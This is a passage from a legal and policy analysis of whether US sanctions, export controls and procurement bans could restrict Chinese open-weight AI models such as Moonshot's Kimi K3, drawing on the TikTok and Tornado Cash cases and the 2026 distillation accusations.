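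The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this approach in 2011 in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, a criminal case about a chemical engineer's software dealings with Iran. Under its ruling, OFAC may regulate works that a seller tailors to one buyer, but not works that circulate widely in a standard form.

If weights count as information at all, the exemption covers the published K3 files, because they existed before anyone downloaded them and everyone gets the same ones. It would not cover an American law firm that paid Moonshot to train a special version of K3 on the firm's contracts, or an investor who paid in advance for Moonshot's next model.

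OFAC's regulations also suggest that public software can qualify as informational material. Its definition for the narcotics sanctions, *Information and informational materials*, excludes exports of controlled software that is "not publicly available". OFAC would hardly need this exclusion if software could never be informational material.

The definitions differ slightly between programs. The Treasury Department's *Information or informational materials*, from the Iran rules, limits the exclusion to exports, as the statute does. The Cuba rules reprinted by CustomsMobile do not have that limit, but both sets of rules exclude software only if it is not publicly available. According to a commentary printed with the narcotics definition, OFAC interprets all the definitions alike. K3 is publicly available, so this exclusion should not affect it under any of the three definitions.

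### The 2020 TikTok cases

In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app with more than 100 million American users. The Commerce Department then forbade American companies to distribute the app, host it or carry its traffic. The rules did not formally apply to users, but without these services the app would have stopped working for them.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who earned money from their TikTok videos sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone compared the videos to the films and photographs that the statute mentions. The government argued that it was targeting commercial transactions and that any harm to the exchange of videos was incidental. Beetlestone replied that Congress had rejected that defense in 1988. In her view, the exemption depends on a measure's effect on informational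 materials, and this measure would have stopped Americans from exchanging them on the app altogether.

The government also relied on OFAC's rule about finished works, arguing that most TikTok videos don't exist until someone uses the app to make them. Beetlestone declined to join what she called a "metaphysical debate" about when a video exists. She read the Third Circuit's decision as protecting the wide exchange of information, which shutting down TikTok would clearly damage.

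Five weeks later, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also ruled for TikTok, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), but he used a different test. He held that a measure indirectly regulates information only if controlling information is one of its goals. In his example, the exemption might not apply if a government shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers, but it would apply if the government wanted to stop the news or keep out Russian propaganda, even if it acted only against the paper's banks and ink suppliers.

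TikTok won under this test because officials had stated in writing that they wanted to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States and to stop users' text, images and video from reaching China.

Both rulings were preliminary decisions by trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree with them. Lawfare notes that the order never took effect. President Biden revoked it in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the exemption.

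The difference between the tests could decide a case about Moonshot. Suppose OFAC listed the company for stealing American technology, and Hugging Face then took down the K3 page. Nichols would probably regard the lost downloads as incidental, because punishing theft is a permissible goal. Beetlestone would look at how much the listing reduced the flow of information. The reduction might be smaller than in the TikTok case, because people could still get K3 from other sites, while TikTok's users had no substitute for the app.

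Official statements also matter under Nichols's test. The government pointed out that in 2014 Congress had authorized IEEPA sanctions for cyber-espionage. Nichols answered that this law created no exception to the exemption, and that one measure can target both espionage and information. If the Treasury announced that it was punishing Moonshot for theft and also keeping Chinese models out of American hands, the second goal could make the sanctions legally vulnerable, provided that weights count as information.

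### Are weights information?

The argument that model weights are informational materials begins with the breadth of the text. Congress wrote "any information", in any format, and by 1994 companies were already selling software on CD-ROMs. A table of rainfall measurements is information even though few people would read it through, and a file of weights is also a table of numbers. People also learn from such files, as when researchers study them to find out how a model stores facts.

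But nearly everything Congress listed carries something that a person reads, watches or listens to. Willett held that the general words in OFAC's list of property cover only the same kind of thing as the specific items, which helped Tornado Cash's users. A court could apply the same rule to Congress's list, against K3's users. It might conclude that CD-ROMs are listed because of the text and pictures they hold, and that K3 is closer to a machine in digital form.

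The broad reading is also hard to limit. If every digital file is information, the president could not use IEEPA to stop imports of hacking tools from a listed spyware company. A court could try to avoid this by protecting only files published for anyone to study and use, but that distinction has little support in the statute's text because the exemption also covers commercial trade.

The argument that the exemption covers a freely published weight file seems slightly stronger than the argument against, because the statute is broadly worded and OFAC's own definition appears to accept public software. But the conference report ties the exemption to the First Amendment, and a judge who thinks that weights are not speech could cite that link to deny that they are information.

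Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, made a related argument about a hosted model, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. The company lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of the June 2026 export order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The complaint alleged that the order exceeded both the export control statute and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay cites the complaint for the claim that Fable and its answers are informational materials, and treats the claim as arguable.

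Legion's argument had a basic problem because the exemption limits IEEPA, and the Commerce Department had relied on the export control statute. The export rules have a similar exception for published software. The essay calls this exception a plausible way out for Anthropic, but that seems doubtful for a model whose weights it had not published.

A hosted model also fits poorly under OFAC's rule about finished works, because it generates each answer only when a customer asks a question. Published weights have the opposite problem, because they are finished and identical for everyone but less obviously information than a page of text. Beetlestone's approach would help Legion more than OFAC's rule does, because she focused on the size of the exchange rather than on when each item was created.

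The lawsuit ended without a ruling on any of this. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, according to Steptoe. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

### The cases on code as speech

The argument that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when the government required a license to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement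 to get official permission before speaking. The decision has little formal authority, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code for his course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

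The third case shows how much that qualification matters. Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him. In 2001, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that the program was speech, and said that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one written in English. But the court upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any information it gave programmers.

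The Tornado Cash users cited *Junger* and *Corley* in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, where Pitman found that the sanctions did not involve the First Amendment. He wrote that developers could still analyze the code and teach with it, but could not "execute it" to carry out transactions. None of the users had shown that the listing had discouraged them from working with the code.

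The users also argued that the sanctions stopped them from donating privately to political causes. Pitman agreed that donating is protected, but said that nobody has a constitutional right to donate through a particular bank or service. He noted that Tyler Almeida, who had donated to Ukraine, did not say in his sworn statement that he had stopped donating or could not donate another way.

The users dropped the speech claim on appeal, so the Fifth Circuit's decision contains no ruling on code as speech. Their reasons were probably tactical, though this is an inference from the record and not an explanation they gave. OFAC's permission to publish the code had removed the clearest injury, and there was little evidence that anyone had kept silent. Judges also generally prefer to decide a case on a statute when possible, and a win under IEEPA would free the pools from sanctions without a constitutional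 dispute.

Pitman's distinction between studying code and executing it is much less useful for weights, because running a model like K3 is one of the main ways to study it. Running K3 on a laptop can also be purely private, whereas executing Tornado Cash moves money through a contract that other people use.

### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They want the government to be able to stop the release of dangerous models, and look for policies that would hold up in court. They cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein*, which they read as excluding object code from speech because it instructs a machine rather than a person. This is a misreading, because the majority expressly left open whether object code is speech.

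A better argument for their conclusion is that weights don't express ideas the way source code does. Junger's code expressed ideas that he could explain line by line and other programmers could read. Nobody writes K3's weights individually, and nobody can read them as a message from Moonshot.

This is a serious argument, but unreadability alone cannot rule out protection. A music file is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, and it is protected because a player turns it into a song. The better distinction is that a recording reproduces a musician's performance, whereas a model produces text that nobody wrote in advance. Whether that difference matters depends partly on whether the Constitution protects only speakers or also people who want to receive and use information.

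The second view has some support. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. Foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not bring a First Amendment claim, but its American users could. Mark and Scher also accept that the First Amendment likely protects text that people create with language models. A ban on running K3 would limit that activity even if the weights are only a tool, much as a ban on printing presses would limit newspapers.

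EFF, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit, argued in June 2026 that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It was writing about Anthropic's hosted models and did not discuss weights, so its argument is more persuasive about people's access to tools than about whether weights themselves express ideas. EFF also accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded".

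### Which test a court would apply

Courts judge the government's reasons for a restriction by tests of varying strictness, called levels of scrutiny. Mark and Scher's view of weights implies the most lenient test, unless a court focuses on the text that users create. EFF's analogy with encryption implies at least the intermediate test, and a stricter one if the government objects to the content of a model's output. The last column of the table gives the likely outcome for a ban on downloading a model that can, for instance, break into the software that runs power stations.

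| How a court sees the ban | What the government must show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts something that is not speech | A rational link to a legitimate goal | The ban survives |
| It restricts speech because of what the model can do (intermediate scrutiny) | An important goal unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening much more speech than necessary | It probably survives if the evidence of danger is specific |
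| It restricts speech because of what the model says (strict scrutiny) | A compelling goal and the least restrictive means | It probably fails |
| It requires a license before publication | Clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a court | It depends on the procedure |

Mark and Scher expect the last kind of measure to survive a court challenge, even if weights are speech, as long as Congress writes the safeguards into law. OFAC's licensing would be harder to defend on that basis because it has no fixed deadline for deciding an application.

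In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at technology controlled by a foreign rival. The 2024 law banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech and unanimously upheld it because of the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. They did not rest the decision on the government's other worry, that China could manipulate what users saw.

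The data argument would work well against Moonshot's hosted service, since customers send their questions to the company's computers. But a university that runs K3 on its own server sends nothing to China, so the government would need another reason to restrict downloaded weights, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to criminals. If the government relied on the model's pro-Chinese answers, it would invite strict scrutiny.

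A ban based on what K3 can do would resemble the order against DeCSS, but it would also stop many unrelated uses. DeCSS had one main use, while K3 can also translate, draft contracts and answer questions about history. The government could reply that nobody can publish only the harmless part of a model, and that users can strip out safeguards after downloading it. That reply is fairly strong if the danger is real and K3 adds to it, but much weaker if Americans can freely download other models with the same abilities. EFF made a similar objection to the order on Anthropic's models, which did not cover comparable ones.

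A listing for theft would be easier to defend under the First Amendment, because it would punish how Moonshot built K3 rather than what K3 does or outputs. In 1986, the Supreme Court applied no First Amendment scrutiny when it let New York close a bookstore used for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped book sales. Moonshot's American users could still object that a ban on downloading K3 goes well beyond punishing the company.

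Americans who want to work with a sanctioned developer have a separate claim, because advice and bug fixes can be speech. The ACLU (2025) made this argument for people who could no longer legally work with the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court after the president sanctioned him. It called for strict scrutiny because the order restricted speech according to whether the speech served the prosecutor. It also objected that the government cited the informational materials exemption in its defense without clearly conceding that the exemption covered the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs won a preliminary injunction in July 2025.

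But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to listed terrorist groups, while stressing that independent advocacy remained legal. Under that distinction, a programmer who posts a fix to K3 for everyone would have a stronger claim to protection than one who develops it with Moonshot's engineers. Moonshot is not a terrorist group, though, so a court might demand a better reason for restricting even the joint work.

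The exemption in IEEPA could protect weights where the First Amendment does not. Suppose the Treasury bans downloads of K3 because the model helps hackers, and proves that it does. A court might well find this reason good enough under intermediate scrutiny. But the ban would have the goal, as well as the effect, of keeping the weights out of the country. If weights are information, it would therefore fail under both Nichols's test and Beetlestone's, however dangerous the model was. The Treasury would have to ask Congress for a new law, which, like the one on TikTok, would have to satisfy only the Constitution.

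## The 2026 threats against Chinese open-weight developers and what sanctions could stop

By early December 2026, the Treasury had threatened to sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models but had not done so. The US government had restricted some Chinese AI companies in other ways, mainly by limiting their access to American chips. Those restrictions seem more likely to delay the next Chinese models than Treasury sanctions would be to remove the current ones from circulation.

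### The threats and the responses

US officials had considered action long before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared. Citing Axios, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but that other officials blocked them for fear of stifling innovation. Also in 2025, a committee of several agencies approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but they were still not on it in June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay to the administration's fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

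Beijing soon showed that it would retaliate. The Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies to 188 that month, barring Alibaba and Baidu from defense contracts starting 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). China responded on 22 June by banning exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, as Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reported. Two of the ten were rare-earth producers.

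The US government moved much faster against an American developer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

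Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself, and finds it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In practice, though, access over the internet is easier to cut off than published weights. One letter could shut down Fable worldwide because a single American company controlled it, but nobody can shut down a model once its developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

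Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that independent rankings placed the model between first and third in the world. On 20 July, Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on all Chinese open-source models, and officials distanced themselves from the report. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign developers for stealing from American companies. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) said that such sanctions would be a significant escalation.

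On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models, meaning that it trained its own models on their answers. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable as one source for K3. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using more of these chips in Thailand. Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when distillation crosses the line into theft. Moonshot denied distilling American models, according to TechRadar.

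In September, the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, but the public evidence is thin. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies' advisory contained no evidence. China's commerce ministry had argued in July that the Chinese and American models were released too close together for distillation to explain the results.

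The ministry's argument has some force for Fable. Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable between 12 June and 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 about two weeks later. But developers can add distilled answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used older American models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would benefit from restrictions on Moonshot, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. That suggests Moonshot did much of the work itself, though it could still have broken the rules.

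Bessent and Kratsios both objected to theft, not to the publication of weights. On that ground, a Chinese company that distilled an American model and kept the weights private would be as exposed to sanctions as Moonshot, while one that trained an open model without theft would not be. OFAC, by contrast, objected to what Tornado Cash's published software did for criminals.

OFAC would still have to show that distillation falls under the cyber order, which covers intellectual property and confidential business information taken by cyber means. Anthropic sells Fable's ordinary answers to any customer, so they are hard to call confidential, even if the customer breaks the terms of service. The hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers is easier to call confidential. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic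 accused distillers in October of extracting this reasoning.

American technology companies mostly opposed broad restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's copy of the letter calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. OpenAI also signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Nearly 200 start-ups also warned that losing cheap models would raise their costs, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

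Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's post rules out sanctions on a developer that has stolen something. But sanctioning Moonshot would also restrict the use of K3, even without a ban on the model, because K3's license requires large cloud platforms to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which they could not do if OFAC listed the company.

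China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" on the same day and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language *商务部回应美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁* (2026) reported that the ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. The sanctions threats also put the two governments' planned talks on AI at risk, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026).

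The measures that followed in the autumn concerned chips. In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including the Alibaba subsidiary Apex and the computing firm Megaspeed. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) attributes the listings to the risk that the companies would divert AI chips. A new Commerce rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November. OFAC had still not listed any developer for distillation or for publishing a model.

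### What each tool reaches

The government can act against the developer, its suppliers, its customers or the model itself. Most of these actions would not affect a copy of K3 that an American already has.

| Tool | What it restricts | Effect on a copy already in the United States | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN designation | Payments to the developer and all other dealings with it | Probably none | Threatened |
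| Entity List | Exports of American goods and technology to the developer | None | No listing for distillation |
| Executive Order 13873 | Buying, importing or using technology from a foreign adversary | Could forbid its use | Officials blocked draft rules in 2025 |
| Procurement bans | What government agencies and contractors buy or use | Forbids its use in the government work covered | Contract bans in force; bans on models proposed |
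| Remote computing rule | Chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies | None | In force |

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how little the Entity List affects published weights. The Commerce Department listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events while investigating a break-in to its systems. According to Uren, the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the analysis because it required sending them real attack commands. The listing did not prevent Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 because it restricts only exports to Z.AI.

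Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, comes closest to giving the government the power to ban the model. It lets the commerce secretary prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an undue risk. The order covers the use of such technology as well as its purchase.

The order the Commerce Department would use rests on IEEPA, so the informational materials exemption limits it too. It applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. If Moonshot has no interest in an American university's copy of K3, the Commerce Department would have as much trouble restricting that copy as OFAC would.

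The department's action against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is an example of what a ban under this order can do. In 2024 the department prohibited Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already there, but it did not penalize people who kept using them. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, because new viruses keep appearing. Without updates, K3 would still answer questions as well as it did when its owner downloaded it.

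Procurement bans avoid the property problem because the government is acting as a customer. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would bar the Defense Department from buying, deploying or using models associated with ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Zhou, the ban also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would apply a similar ban to the whole federal government and cover software built on Chinese models.

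Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. The House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

For defense work, the clause on derivative models would settle whether a ban on K3 also covers an American company's fine-tuned version. OFAC would find that question very hard, but the Defense Department would only have to show where the weights came from.

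The clause could also cover an American model trained heavily on a Chinese model's answers. China's commerce ministry claims that many American companies have trained models this way. If that is true, some of them could lose defense business without having used any Chinese weights.

Enforcing the clause would be difficult, because a company can rename a fine-tuned model and its customers may not know what it is based on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. The ban could still reach beyond defense work, because a software company with both military and private customers might drop K3 from its whole product rather than maintain two versions.

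The November rule on remote computing applies to the other end of the supply chain. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the Commerce Department had not treated renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import.

A seller of advanced chips now needs a license if it knows a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model. A small firm renting a few machines would fall far below it, but a developer training a model the size of K3 would probably exceed it.

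The rule also casts doubt on one of Kratsios's accusations. If Moonshot only rented GB300 chips in Thailand before November, that was probably legal under the department's earlier position. His claim that the company acquired servers containing the chips is more serious, because restrictions on the chips themselves were already in force.

### A sanctioned mixer and a sanctioned model

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN list, the first steps would probably resemble those of August 2022. Hugging Face would close Moonshot's account and might take down the weights, as GitHub did with the Tornado Cash code. This would make K3 harder to find but would not remove the copies that other people hold.

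K3 is less convenient to copy than a mixer's source code. Downloading its 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. Few people will keep a copy at home, but companies and universities easily can, and a host outside the United States needs only one of those copies to offer the model again.

Losing the cloud platforms would affect more people. When Infura and Alchemy cut off the Tornado Cash website, a determined user could still reach the pools from an ordinary computer. K3 needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most individuals and small firms rely on someone else's machines to run it. If American platforms stopped offering K3, a large company could rent machines and install its own copy, but many smaller customers would probably switch to another model.

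Some American users might switch to K3 on foreign servers. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that computing systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips were already compatible with the model by 28 July. An American who moved from an American cloud to a Chinese one would be sending questions and documents to China, which would be worse for US security than leaving K3 on the American cloud. The SDN listing would forbid buying the service from Moonshot, but not necessarily from an independent foreign host.

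Sanctions could reduce Moonshot's income much more than they did Tornado Cash's. Tornado Cash's pools charged no fees and needed no money to keep running, but Moonshot has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers before it can publish another model. A sanctions listing would cut off its American subscribers and any license fees from American platforms. Banks in other countries would also hesitate to handle its dollar payments, because these usually pass through the United States.

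The immediate loss might be modest, however. Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted K3, so it could give any capacity freed by losing American users to other customers. The loss would matter more once Moonshot had enough capacity to meet demand, or if it needed American investors.

Existing copies of K3 can keep working without updates from Moonshot, much as the main Tornado Cash pools kept running on code from 2020. Users can also fine-tune the model and fix the software around it themselves. But the model would fall behind as competitors improved. Uren cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months. An American company that could not adopt K3's successors might therefore want to replace K3 within a year, even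 though its copy still worked.

The biggest difference concerns the people who stay. When most users left Tornado Cash, those who remained lost privacy, thieves included. A person running K3 alone gets the same answers as someone who shares it with a million others. (Popular models do attract more people who write tools and fix bugs, so losing users has some cost, but it is small and slow by comparison.)

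This makes the case for sanctions weaker for a model than for a mixer. If law-abiding Americans stopped using K3, a hacker who had downloaded it would lose nothing. Amodei similarly thinks that banning American businesses from using such models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate companies.

The House committees' report compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012 and which has been slow and expensive to remove. The comparison is helpful in showing that people adopt cheap technology faster than governments assess it. But a company can often replace a model by changing its software, without removing physical equipment. The government could also put pressure on Huawei's customers through Huawei because they relied on it for parts and repairs, whereas a company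 running its own copy of K3 does not need Moonshot.

### Whether pressure stops later releases or moves them abroad

Sanctions are therefore more promising for affecting models that do not exist yet, because a developer that has not finished training still needs money and computing power and can decide not to publish.

The best evidence that outside pressure slows developers comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually has a major release about every six months, and it expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Z.AI had planned to release its largest model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.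 The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. On 23 November, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one.

None of this shows that the threat of Treasury sanctions works. The delays come from losing access to chips and to American models' answers, and cutting off that access doesn't require an SDN listing. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported that its new defenses had cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. That figure doesn't measure how much worse Chinese models become. Still, such defenses target distillation directly without interfering with anyone's use of published weights.

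A listing would add financial pressure, and even the threat of one could make investors and foreign partners cautious. But Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, six days after Bessent's first warning, along with tools for running the model more efficiently. This is only weak evidence that threats fail, because the company had already announced the date and backing out would have made it look intimidated. Developers may also have noticed that the administration spent months without listing DeepSeek, which would make the threat less frightening.

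Use of Chinese models did not collapse after the threats. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that in early September Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row. OpenRouter covers only part of the market and its users are worldwide, so the figures do not show what American companies did. But they suggest that a developer with fewer American customers could still find plenty elsewhere.

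There is less evidence that threats push hosting and development out of American reach. The work to run K3 on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips is consistent with that claim, but Chinese companies had good reason to do this anyway because export controls had limited their supply of Nvidia chips for years. Feng describes Moonshot as diversifying beyond Nvidia but does not link this to Bessent's warning. Hosting is also easier to move than training. Anyone with a large disk can host weights in another country, but training a new model requires thousands of advanced chips, which the November rule makes harder to rent in third countries.

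A listing could give a developer another reason to publish. If Moonshot could no longer sell anything to Americans, free downloads would be its main remaining way to reach them. Chinese developers value that reach, according to Zixuan Li, Z.AI's product director, who said in 2025 that openness was necessary for people to use the company's models. But free downloads don't pay for training, so a developer could keep publishing only as long as customers elsewhere, investors or the Chinese government covered that cost.

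China may restrict open-weight releases before the United States imposes any sanctions. Uren reports that the Chinese government is considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and he expects it to grow uneasy about releasing powerful systems whose safeguards anyone can remove. Such restrictions would reduce the number of models Chinese developers publish whatever OFAC does, so a fall in releases would not show whether the American threats had any effect.
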